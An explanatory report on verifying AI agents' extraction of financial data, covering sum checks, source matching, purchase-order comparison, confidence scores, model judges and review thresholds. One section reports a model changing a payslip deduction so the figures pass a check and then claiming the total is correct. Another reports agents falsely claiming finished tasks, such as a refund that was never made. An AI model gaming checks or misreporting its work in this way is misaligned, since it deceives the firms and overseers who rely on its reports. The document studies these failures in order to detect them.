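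Accounting identities are equations that a company's accounts must satisfy, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted 1,942 single errors in the financial statements of 43 large American companies and tested a program that checks 15 such identities.

| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Linked figures in different statements disagree | 100% |
| One figure changed by a set percentage | 32.0% |
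| Items or subtotals do not add up | 31.0% |
| Figures disagree with the previous year | 14.2% |
| All errors | 52.8% |

The size of an error hardly mattered when the program's tolerance for differences was close to zero. The program found the error if a rule covered the changed figure, and otherwise missed even a change of 20%. Raising the tolerance to 1% lowered the share of errors found to 38.6%, and raising it to 5% lowered the share to 21.5%.

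The 15 rules raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets of statements, but Panda had chosen rules that those statements satisfied exactly and had calculated some missing figures to fit the rules. With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every clean set. One added rule compared spending on equipment with total cash used for investing, which also includes acquisitions and other items absent from the data. Missing data can therefore make a sound company's figures look wrong by more than 1,000%.

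Auditors have a similar problem with rules that search ledgers for suspicious entries. *AuditCopilot*, a paper on using language models for this work, describes "overwhelming false positives" from such rules. Other contradictions are hard to express as sums. One of the 23 kinds that Tumpati and colleagues planted in their business documents is a customer's invalid tax exemption certificate.

### Row and page counts

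An agent that skips the second page of the invoice and recalculates the total will report $787.50. The figures add up, so only a count reveals the omission. If the first page is marked "1 of 2", a program can check whether the agent opened both pages. It can also compare the number of transactions on a bank statement with the number of rows in the output.

The count has to come from the source or from the log of tool calls, because the agent may also invent the number of rows it says it read. On the example invoice, a separate program would count three line items and flag the agent's record, which has four. If the agent had dropped the $90 item when it invented the $30 one, the counts would match and the record would pass. The program raises false alarms when it counts a repeated heading as an item, or counts an item twice because its description runs over two lines.

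Aggarwal and colleagues also extracted the hierarchy of budget headings from two places in each volume and compared the two versions. Depending on the volume, 74% to 97% of the comparisons matched exactly. A mismatch can reveal a missing heading even when all the remaining amounts add up.

### Finding each value in the source

A source match checks whether each output value appears in the document, most simply by searching the whole text. On the example invoice, this search finds neither $828 nor $913.50, so it catches the transposed digits and the record with the invented item. A loose search would accept the item's $30 amount, because the invoice contains "30 days". It would also accept 20418, which appears on the invoice as the delivery-note number.

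The program must check where a number came from to catch a real number in the wrong field. The agent can supply a short quotation and its position for every value, such as "Invoice no. 10457" at the top of page 1. Software then confirms that the quotation appears at that position, contains the value and has the right label. "Delivery note 20418" would fail as the source for an invoice number because its label is wrong. This check can still accept a value from the wrong row of a table or from another customer's invoice, unless the program also checks the row and the document.

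Correct values can fail a source match too. "3 March" may appear in the source as "03/03", and a calculated average may not appear there at all. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a program that compares an agent's answers with known tool results. It accepts unit conversions and simple calculations such as averages and ranges. These allowances prevent false alarms but make an invented number more likely to match something by accident.

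On the simpler receipts in the study by Hemmer and colleagues, the source match rejected nothing. On the more complex ones, it rejected 39% of all records and, according to the published percentages, 29% of the fully correct ones. It may have rejected correct records because the model had repaired misread characters from context or written values in a slightly different form. The researchers regard recognition errors as a minor problem for receipts, but they might be a larger problem for a firm that had to check all those correct records by hand.

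#### Does source matching give "zero hallucination"?

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, combine several of these checks into one score. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to companies. Their worked example scores an extracted total as

score = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × label match + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × range,

where each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model transposes two digits and returns €1,243.56, only the format and range checks pass, so the score falls to 0.30.

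The last two rows of the table apply the same weights to cases that the paper does not score.

| Value in the total field | Exact match | Label match | Format | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total with two digits transposed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Real subtotal entered as the total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Wrong total copied from misread text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

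A cut-off of 0.50 would reject the transposed total but accept the subtotal. The error in the bottom row is more serious because no cut-off would catch it. A scan contains no text until a program or a model has read it. If that first reading turns an 8 into a 3, the agent copies the 3, which passes the source match. The system sends pages with a recognition grade below 85% to a stronger vision model, but such a model can replace a stained digit with a plausible guess. A sum check might still catch a wrong total, but a misread name or contract number would probably go undetected.

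The system also accepts approximate matches in case the formatting differs, which adds another risk that it will accept a wrong number. For example, €1,243.56 and €1,234.56 share seven of their eight characters after the euro sign in the same order. The transposed total gets no credit for this similarity in the worked example, but a more generous setting could accept it.

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified public version of the score on 2,700 responses from older models, in which people had marked the hallucinations. In random pairs of one faulty and one sound response, the score ranked the faulty one as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 67% for text written from structured records, the task most like extraction.

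The method found 95% of the faulty responses involving structured data, and the researchers call it a strong detector for that kind of data. But their precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 93% of all responses in that group. About 64% of all responses in the group were faulty, so flagging every one would have been almost as precise (64% against 65%). The test used whole responses, not single extracted fields, so it may understate how well the method works on invoices.

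The paper describes its title as a commitment that no hallucination will reach a user unnoticed, but it also states that some errors will still escape. The test results do not come close to supporting "zero", and the misread scan shows that the system's design does not guarantee it either.

### Purchase orders, bank feeds and earlier records

All the checks so far compare the agent's output with itself or with the document. A purchase order gives an independent figure, because the firm wrote it before the supplier issued the invoice. If it lists three items for $840 plus 5% tax, the program calculates a total of $882 and flags both $828 and $913.50. This check would miss the wrong invoice number, because the purchase order doesn't contain one. The supplier's monthly statement, which lists invoice numbers and amounts, would reveal all three errors.

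Agreement with such a record is strong evidence that a figure is correct, because an agent that hasn't seen the record is unlikely to match it by chance. Suppose an invented total has a 1 in 1,000 chance of equalling the amount on the purchase order, and a correct total nearly always equals it. By the odds formula used earlier, a match then raises the odds that the total is correct almost a thousandfold. Checking that the figures add up to the total hardly raises those odds if the agent could have invented all the figures together.

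The advantage disappears if the agent can read the purchase order. In the earlier example, the agent silently substituted the purchase order's total of $861, which would pass this check. Bank feeds can also lose their independence. If the firm pays $913.50 because the agent's record gives that amount, the bank will later confirm a payment of $913.50. An incoming payment from a customer is better evidence because somebody else chose the amount.

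Outside records can also disagree with correct invoices, because a supplier may deliver half an order, raise a price or add freight. Firms therefore often allow a small difference, but a tolerance of 5% would accept the total of $913.50, which is 3.6% too high.

Software can use earlier invoices to help detect duplicates. *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) describes a system that calculates a short code, called a hash, from each submission and flags any hash that matches an earlier one. Changing a single character normally changes the hash, so if the hash included the invoice number, the record with 20418 would cause this check to miss the duplicate.

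Public companies have more outside records to check against. *VeriFin* (2026) checks a model's financial claims against figures in XBRL, a machine-readable format for company filings. To check a claim about Apple's operating expenses for its 2025 financial year, a program can add the filed amounts for research and development ($34,550 million) and for selling and administration ($27,601 million), then compare the total, $62,151 million, with the model's figure. A small private supplier usually has no such public filing.

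The next table shows how each check handles the three faulty records if the firm allows no difference from the purchase order.

| Check | Transposed digits | Invented item | Wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, range and dates | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Sums | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Row count from the source | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Value anywhere in the source | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
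| Value beside its label | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Purchase order | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Supplier's statement | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |

### A test on mortgage documents

Shu and colleagues built LAVA to help bank staff check mortgage applications against written rules. The system works in four stages:

1. It identifies the type and date of each document and selects the rules that apply.
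2. It extracts the contents in a form that preserves tables and groups of fields.
3. It adds explanations of specialist terms and sorts each rule into arithmetic or other reasoning.
4. For arithmetic, a language model writes a formula and ordinary software calculates it. A second model checks that the formula fits the rule and can request up to two corrections. For other rules, a language model answers directly.

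LAVA therefore combines ordinary software with model judgement. The researchers tested it on about 1,000 scanned documents from Canadian mortgage applications, using several dozen rules from the bank's experts. They compared it with three simpler set-ups, which gave the model page images with recognised text, recognised text alone, or cleaned-up text without the layout. Every set-up used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

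| Kind of rule | Hallucination, simpler set-ups | Hallucination, LAVA | Edge-case errors, simpler set-ups | Edge-case errors, LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 1% to 3% | 1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Apply a condition | 4% to 10% | 3% | 23% to 27% | 2% |
| Reason in several steps | 30% to 33% | 18% | 82% to 90% | 17% |
| Check a simple calculation | 5% to 8% | 3% | 34% to 46% | 11% |
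| Check a calculation with special conditions | 15% to 30% | 5% | 86% to 92% | 8% |

"Hallucination" here includes both wrong formulas and invented values, so the rates cover more than fabrication. Edge cases made up 10% to 25% of the pairs of documents and rules. In one example, a payslip lists earnings, then a subtotal of $1,663.44, then a deduction of $38.44. Software that adds every line as earnings gets $3,365.32 instead of the correct $1,625.00 and raises a false alarm.

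Shu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to test what each contributed. When the language model did the arithmetic itself, the share of wrong answers on calculations with special conditions rose from 7% to 56%. This supports leaving calculation to ordinary software, although the change also removed the second model's check of the formula. Extraction mattered at least as much, since the system got 66% of those answers wrong when it had only page images to work from.

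LAVA used 25% to 45% fewer input tokens than the two set-ups with uncleaned text, because it extracted each document once and reused the result for every rule. Compared with the stripped-down versions, the full system added fewer than 3,000 tokens per rule, or about $0.009 at Claude 3.7's price. Thirty rules would therefore add less than $0.30 per document.

The bank's own staff ran this test on private documents, so outsiders can't repeat it. They also gave every set-up the right rules for each document, so the first stage wasn't tested. Even with the right rules, LAVA hallucinated in 18% of the checks that needed several steps of reasoning.

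### When the agent can see the check

When a check fails, developers often send the error back to the model so that it can try again. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), on extracting data about solar cells from research papers, describes a system that adds the error message to the request and allows up to three more attempts. This is sensible if the model has left out a bracket. If a sum is wrong, though, the model can pass the check either by rereading the document or by changing a number to make the sum work.

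Shu and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a payslip whose five deductions add up to $7,733.44, although the stated total is $7,633.44. The model should report the mismatch, but in their example it changes a deduction from $660.50 to $560.50 and reports that the total is correct. Ordinary software checking the altered deductions would find that they match the total. It would also miss the invented office supplies in the earlier example, because they made the ledger balance.

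The effect can occur even when the model does not see the check. Hemmer and colleagues had another small model, without special training, read each of the simpler receipts 16 times instead of once, and kept a reading that passed all the checks when there was one. The number of receipts with a passing record rose from 44 to 83 in every 100, but according to the published percentages, the number of fully correct records among them rose only from 2 to 3. Most of the additional passing records were therefore wrong. The model was weak, and a better one would add more correct records, but the passing rate alone would not show how many were correct.

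VeriFin's feedback gives the model a target calculated from a company's filings. A model that copies this target will normally get the right figure, because the figure comes from the filings. If the target were calculated from the agent's own entries, copying it would not protect against errors in those entries.

A firm can reduce the risk by running some checks only on the finished record, when the agent can no longer respond to them. If the firm does let the agent try again, the error message can name the page to reread without giving the expected amount. The program should then repeat the source match on every value that changed. That would catch the altered deduction, because $560.50 does not appear on the payslip.

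## Can a confidence score or a second model find the errors?

Rule-based checks miss invented values that break no rules, so developers also try to estimate how likely each value is to be wrong. They look for signs of uncertainty in the model that extracted it, or use a second model to compare it with the document. Both approaches find some errors, but they can raise many false alarms and tend to fail when a model makes the same mistake every time.

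### Four warning signals

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence. The developer asks for a number from 0 to 100 with each value, which the model generates like any other text. The scores are calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so that about 90% of values scored 90 are right. In the cheque study, GPT-4.1's scores were misleading because some of its errors had higher scores than usual.

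Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reviewer decide which fields to check. For example, an agent could get 99% of fields right and give every field a confidence of 99%. Researchers usually measure how well a score separates wrong values from right ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong value gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that separate the values perfectly give 1.

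Some providers also return the probability of each token, so a program can often tell a guessed digit from a clear one even though a reader can't. A common score is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens. If a total has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.10, the average is 0.47, compared with 0.01 if all five have a probability of 0.99. In a 200-token record, the same doubtful digit raises the average only from 0.01 to 0.02, so the program should score each field separately.

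Software can also ask the model to read the same document several times, with a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary, and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy does this after grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "$882" and "882.00". If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, then

SE = −∑ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

The table shows four possible sets of ten readings of the example invoice, whose true total is $882.

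| Ten readings of the total | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| $882 every time | 0 |
| $882 seven times, $832 twice, $852 once | 0.80 |
| Ten different amounts | 2.30 |
| $832 every time | 0 |

The wrong answer in the bottom row gets the same score as the right answer in the top row.

Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples all measure how sure the extracting model is. A model judge instead compares the output with the document and assesses whether the document supports each value. The judge can be a different model or another call to the same one.

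### Why a repeated error defeats sampling

Sampling works well on blind guesses. If a stain covers one digit and the model picks each of the ten digits with equal probability, the chance that ten readings all agree is one in a billion. But if a smudged 8 looks like a 3 and the model reads it as a 3 in 95% of attempts, the chance that all ten readings give 3 is about 60%. The invented $267.75 for office supplies would be even harder to catch, because every run that takes the shortcut of calculating the amount by subtraction gets the same figure.

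*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared errors that vary between samples with errors that a model repeats. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but made repeated errors about as often as smaller models or more often. All four types of detection method tested had difficulty with repeated errors. As models improve, comparing samples may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

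In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at BNY, the bank behind the earlier cheque experiments, tested sampling and token probabilities on seven sets of questions. They usually collected ten answers to each question, or 20 for cheques. Depending on the set, for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model answered wrongly, all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero.

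The table gives the AUROC of several scores for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models they tested.

| Score | Handwritten cheques | Finance and law questions | Financial summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Entropy based on degrees of similarity | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities across samples | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Best trained combination of both signals | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

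Semantic entropy probably failed partly because of how the software grouped the answers. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers with similar lists. Two amounts that differ in one digit have nearly the same list, so some real disagreements would have counted as agreement. The entropy in the second row, which uses the degree of similarity without sorting answers into groups, did much better on cheques and summaries. When the output is an amount or a date, a program can avoid the problem by comparing the values exactly.

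The token score in the third row is

*U* = (1/*N*) ∑ *H*ᵢ + Var(*ℓ*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of samples, *H*ᵢ is the average uncertainty among the candidate tokens in sample *i*, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the average log probability of the tokens that the model chose. GPT-5.4's provider returned only one candidate for each token, which makes *H*ᵢ zero. The score therefore measured only how much the model's confidence varied between samples, yet it did best on the cheques.

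Token probabilities catch only some of the repeated errors. Among questions whose samples formed a single group, 21% to 56% of wrong answers were scored as more certain than the typical right answer, depending on the question set. A classifier trained on both signals was best or tied for best in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and question set, but it needs labelled examples from the kind of documents the firm processes. On every question set, the leading method's advantage over at least one other method could be due to chance.

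### The claim of a 92% reduction

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, measures how much the document contributed to an answer. The method compares the probability of the answer *A* to a question *Q* with and without the evidence *E*:

Δ*L* = ln P(*A* | *Q*, *E*) − ln P(*A* | *Q*).

A large positive difference suggests that the model used the document, and a difference near zero suggests that it did not. A classifier combines this difference with semantic entropy and other features. The method suits fabrication well because an invented total does not come from the page. The paper's title claims that the method cuts the hallucination rate by 92%, but this figure comes from a small, artificial test.

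Singha took 100 questions and answers based on company filings and earnings calls and made a false version of each answer, for a total of 200 answers. The changes included altering a number by 10% to 50%, swapping a name, reversing a claim and adding an invented fact. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared.

The system reached 92% by withholding the 70% of answers that it rated riskiest. Of the 60 that remained, two (3.3%) were false. When Singha used semantic entropy alone to choose which 60 answers to keep, 26 (43.3%) were false, and the 92% is the reduction from 26 to two. A firm that withheld 70% of the invoices in the example batch would still have 700 to process by hand.

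Semantic entropy was also a very weak baseline. As the paper defines it, it depends on the question and the evidence but not on the answer being tested, so true and false versions of an answer should get about the same score. Its AUROC was 0.50. The full method reached 0.89, but one of its features penalises answers that contradict the evidence, and Singha created some of the false answers by introducing such contradictions. Singha acknowledges that this may inflate the result.

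The method depends heavily on real token probabilities. Claude 3 Haiku's provider did not supply them, so Singha substituted rough estimates, and the AUROC fell to 0.59. Singha describes the work as a controlled study of the mechanism and leaves naturally occurring hallucinations to future research.

### Why planted errors can be easier to find

Researchers plant errors so that they know exactly where the errors are. But natural errors are probable enough for the model to generate, and planted errors often aren't. A method based on token probabilities may therefore do better in the test than in real use.

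Planting an error can also leave traces that make it easier to find. Panda raised a figure of $532 million by 0.5%, to $534.66 million, in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 planted errors in a test with such figures. It found 79% after Panda rounded the planted figures to match the rest of the statement.

An answer's length can also indicate an error. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, examined PHANTOM, a collection of 15,443 pairs of true and false answers about American company filings. The false answers averaged 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0, so a detector could do fairly well by counting words without checking the filing.

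### How often model judges raise false alarms

A second model can catch every error by flagging everything, including correct work. Panda gave 14 models financial statements and a checklist of relationships to verify, and nine flagged at least 95% of the 43 error-free sets of statements. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 43, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none.

The arithmetic in these false alarms was usually right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other assets that the shortened statement did not list. Panda's checklist probably encouraged this mistake, since it described some totals as if they were the sum of the listed items. Panda wrote a version of the instructions that warns about missing items but did not test it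 on the models. A firm's own checklist could cause the same problem, and the firm would notice only if it tested the judge on correct records as well as faulty ones.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese documents from nine financial settings, including research reports, insurance contracts and prospectuses. GPT-4o generated the 4,123 errors in the documents, and human experts checked them. GPT-4o also had the best overall score of the models tested, and having generated the errors may have helped it.

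| Kind of error | Errors GPT-4o found | GPT-4o's flags that were correct | Errors people found | People's flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as 31 April | 79% | 39% | 61% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52% | 43% | 45% | 85% |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57% | 28% | 44% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the human reviewers, but most of its flags were marked wrong. A flag counted as correct only if it also named the right type of error, so some of the flags marked wrong pointed to real errors. Long documents were much harder. The best combined score for detections and correct flags was about 60% on industry research reports and under 10% on bond prospectuses. He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, and newer models may do better.

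A model used as a judge misses some types of error more often than others. Chen and colleagues generated false answers in nine categories and asked a model to detect them. It missed 5.3% of the invented regulatory claims and 6.8% of the altered numbers, but 38.2% of the reasoning errors. In several categories, it was more likely to miss false answers that differed more from the correct one. The length of the filing did not affect how often it missed errors.

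The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, and a second version's was 95.6%. But about 89% of the test answers were false, so a program that flagged every answer would have been about 89% accurate. According to the paper, the second version compared each answer with the correct one, which a firm would not have.

### When a judge believes the agent's report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claimed to have completed customer-service tasks when the database showed otherwise. One agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist. False claims like this made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks.

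Five models judged transcripts of the agents' work under five sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest AUROC, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full specification of the task. The judges tended to rate a run as complete if the agent wrote confidently, whether or not it had succeeded.

Advani trained a small classifier on words and word pairs from labelled runs, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that when each method flagged the riskiest 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but nearly half in the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could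 have found only about a fifth of them. AUROC does not depend on this proportion, so it gives a better comparison, and the classifier's 0.83 is still well above the judge's 0.64.

These results may be too pessimistic for document work, because the judges could not check the database, whereas a judge of extracted data can check the invoice. The results are still a good reason to show the judge only the page and the extracted value, without the agent's explanation.

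### When two models make the same mistake

Comparing two models' readings is like having two people enter the same data, and it works well only if the models make different errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a person can use disagreement between models to find possible errors even when a vote would pick the wrong answer.

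*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in much larger sets of test results. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would give the same wrong answer to a third of the questions they both missed. Two closely related Llama models did so on 97%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A firm that picks the two most accurate models may therefore find that they make the same errors more often than it expects.

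How many errors a second model can find in extracted data depends on how often it is also wrong where the first model is wrong, and how often it then gives the same wrong value. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines similar quantities. The table applies both shares to the batch of 1,000 invoices, where the first model got 400 of 40,000 fields wrong. It assumes that the second model also gets 400 fields wrong and that software flags every difference.

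| Second model also wrong on the first model's errors | Same wrong value in those cases | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Correct fields flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as if independent | 87% | 397 | 3 | 396 |
| 30% | 87% | 296 | 104 | 280 |
| 60% | 87% | 191 | 209 | 160 |
| 60% | 10% | 376 | 24 | 160 |

The second reading finds almost every error in the first row but fewer than half in the third. The number of flags also falls, from 793 to 351, so a manager could think the agent's work had improved when the drop comes from errors that both readings share.

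The 87% comes from multiple-choice questions, where there are few wrong options and one may be especially plausible. Two models that each invent a bank account number will almost never invent the same one, so the bottom row is more realistic for blind guesses. The third row is more realistic when both models misread a smudged digit or misunderstand a tax rule. *Too Consistent to Detect* also found that the errors one model repeats often differ from those another model repeats, and it improved detection by adding evidence from inside a second model. A second model can therefore help even though its errors are not independent of the first's.

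### Detections and false alarms in 1,000 invoices

An AUROC doesn't show how many fields a person would have to check, so the next table converts it into numbers for the example batch. It assumes that the risk scores of correct and incorrect fields follow normal curves with the same spread. The columns correspond to false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 15% among the 39,600 correct fields, the range that Pawar and colleagues examined.

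| AUROC | Errors found with 396 false alarms | With 1,980 | With 5,940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 14 | 51 | 119 |
| 0.81 | 56 | 137 | 233 |
| 0.89 | 111 | 214 | 303 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 301 | 361 |

With the AUROC of 0.81 from the cheque test, a firm that accepted 396 false alarms would find only 56 of the 400 errors. Even with the 0.89 from Singha's artificial test, it would find only 111 for the same number of false alarms. A firm can find more errors by accepting more false alarms, but how many more depends on the documents. Pawar and colleagues found that raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% helped considerably on cheques and very little on financial summaries.

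If false alarms occur independently, a 1% rate puts at least one on about a third of the invoices. Opening those invoices and checking the flagged fields would take about 2.4 hours, using the illustrative times given earlier. At a 15% rate, nearly every invoice has a false alarm and the work takes about 14 hours, still far less than the 67 hours of a full review. But with an AUROC of 0.89, only about one flag in 20 at that rate would be a real error, and people tend to overlook errors when errors are rare.

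### Running costs

Token probabilities come with the original output, so they need no extra calls, but not every provider offers them. On the finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues raised the AUROC of their token score from 0.62 to 0.72 by using three candidates for each token instead of one.

Sampling costs more because the model has to repeat its work. Singha's method makes 12 calls for each answer, which together cost about $0.01 with GPT-3.5-turbo. Checking all 40,000 fields separately would take 480,000 calls and cost about $400, or $0.40 per invoice. That is about two fifths of the $0.98 the agent saved per invoice in the earlier example. Reading each whole invoice ten more times would take only 10,000 calls.

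A judge can check a whole record in one call. Panda reports paying about $1 to $5 per model for 108 sets of financial statements, or roughly 1 to 5 cents each. At that price, checking the 1,000 invoices would cost $10 to $50. Having staff review 396 false alarms would cost about $96 at $40 an hour, so a judge that raises few false alarms may be cheaper overall than one with a lower price per call.

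### Local checkers and outside services

Confidentiality limits a firm's choice of second model. Repeated samples and token probabilities can come from the provider that already processes the document, so no other company has to see it. A second model from another developer may be less likely to repeat the first model's errors, but if it runs on that developer's computers, the firm has to share the document with the developer and meet the contract and privacy requirements described earlier. A second model from the existing provider avoids this but is more likely to repeat the first model's errors.

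A firm can run an open-weight judge on its own computers, so that a different model checks the work without the documents going to a new recipient. Such a judge would not necessarily raise more false alarms than a commercial service. In Panda's test, Gemma 3 27B flagged 21% of the error-free statements, far fewer than most of the commercial models did, but it found only half of the planted errors. Extra training can help. In a study by He and colleagues, training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on financial errors raised its combined score from 43% to 54%, above GPT-4o's 48%. The researchers generated the training errors in the same way as the test errors, so the gain on natural errors may be smaller.

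Advani's classifier is even easier to keep in-house, because it takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge. However, it doesn't transfer well. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised it to about 0.8, so a firm would need to collect such examples from its own documents. The classifier also learns only how unsuccessful runs tend to look and never checks a value against the page.

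Some checks share data in less obvious ways. Pawar and colleagues used text-embedding-3-large, a model that OpenAI runs online, to compare the meaning of answers. A firm that copied this set-up would send every extracted name and amount to OpenAI, even if it had extracted them on its own computers. Using a local program to check whether the values match exactly avoids this.

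## Which outputs should a person still check?

A full review of the 1,000 invoices in the example batch takes about 67 hours. Software checks and risk scores can shorten the review by flagging doubtful fields, but the firm has to decide how doubtful a field must be before a person checks the invoice.

### The break-even error rate

Let *p* be the chance that a value is wrong, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of a check. The earlier rule for opening the source assumed that the reviewer notices every error. With a detection rate of *d*, a check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average and is worth doing when

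*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a check costs $0.50, the reviewer finds 80% of errors and a missed error costs $100, the firm should check every value for which

*p* > 0.50 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.625%,

or one error in 160 values.

The $0.50 pays for 45 seconds of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. Under the illustrative times used earlier, that is enough to open an invoice, check one value and record the check. Once the invoice is open, checking each further value takes 5 seconds and costs about $0.06, so the threshold drops to about 0.07%. A reviewer who opens an invoice to check one doubtful field should therefore check the other important fields too.

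The loss from an error can vary far more than the cost of checking. If a wrong item description costs $2 and a wrong bank account number costs $5,000, the thresholds for checking them are 31% and 0.0125%. A firm could release a description that has a 5% chance of being wrong, but should check an account number that has a 0.1% chance.

### When the estimated risk is wrong

The rule works only if *p* is roughly right. Suppose a score gives each of 1,000 fields a 0.2% chance of error when 2% of them are wrong. The firm releases them all, and the 20 errors cost $2,000. Checking the fields would have cost $500 and left four errors, for a total of $900, so the low estimate costs the firm an extra $1,100. If the estimate is 2% and the true rate is 0.2%, the firm spends $500 on checks that prevent $160 of losses, a net loss of $340.

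A score can rank fields well and still get the probabilities wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o read invoices twice, once by requesting each field by name and once by asking which values the document contained. A classifier combined the agreement between the two readings with other signals, such as the text's legibility. It reached an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 20 percentage points on average. Adjusting the probabilities on separate labelled data cut the gap to 3.4 points and barely changed the ranking. That is still more than five times the 0.625% threshold, although the gap may be smaller among the safest fields.

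Kumar also reports that 99.1% of the fields with the highest confidence were right, compared with 73% of all fields. The test had only 267 fields, so the highest-confidence group must have had one error in roughly 110 fields, and its true error rate could be as high as 4%. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 0.625%, a firm would have to check about 480 fields and find no errors.

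### How much can go through unchecked

Lowering the score a field needs to skip human review leaves less to check, but the extra fields it lets through are riskier than the rest. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at the Singapore bank OCBC, using three public document collections. Their score combines signs of whether the text is legible, whether the value is where that field usually appears on similar pages, and whether the value passes content rules and matches a second model's reading.

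The tests covered two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With a target of at most 10% errors among released fields, at most 7% of fields could be released using the models' stated confidence, compared with 49% to 72% using the combined score.

| Documents | Fields Qwen got right | Released at 5% target, Qwen | Released at 10% target, Qwen | Most that any score could release at 10% | Released at 10% target, both models |
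|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 51.7% | 20.7% | 39.3% | 57% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60.2% | 62.4% | 66.3% | 67% | 72.3% |
| Advertising orders | 63.3% | 25.7% | 60.5% | 70% | 70.8% |

The fifth column applies a limit from Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, to Qwen's accuracy. If a share *μ* of all values is wrong and the firm accepts a share *α* of errors among released values, then even a perfect score must hold back at least

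(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

On the synthetic invoices, Jin's score came within a percentage point of this limit, so only better extraction could have released many more fields. The second model improved extraction by sometimes supplying the right value when Qwen had a wrong one. On real invoices, a better score could still have avoided a good deal of review.

These results are a long way from what a payments department needs. On the real invoices, the system released about 2,500 of some 5,100 fields, and the target allowed about 250 of those to be wrong. The example batch is much easier, since 99% of its fields are right before any review. With a perfect score, the system would need to hold back only about 320 of the 40,000 fields to cut the error rate to 0.2%. With real scores, it has to hold back many more, because they also flag correct fields.

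### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A firm that picks the threshold with the best past results may simply have picked a lucky one. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, add a margin for this. In a simple version, the firm scores a set of fields whose correct values it knows, then chooses the lowest threshold for which

(1 + errors among released fields) / (1 + released fields) ≤ *α*.

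Suppose the target is 1%. A threshold that releases 600 labelled fields with five errors passes, because 6/601 is just under 1%. A lower threshold that releases 700 with eight errors fails, because 9/701 is about 1.3%. Even with no errors, a threshold must release at least 99 labelled fields to pass.

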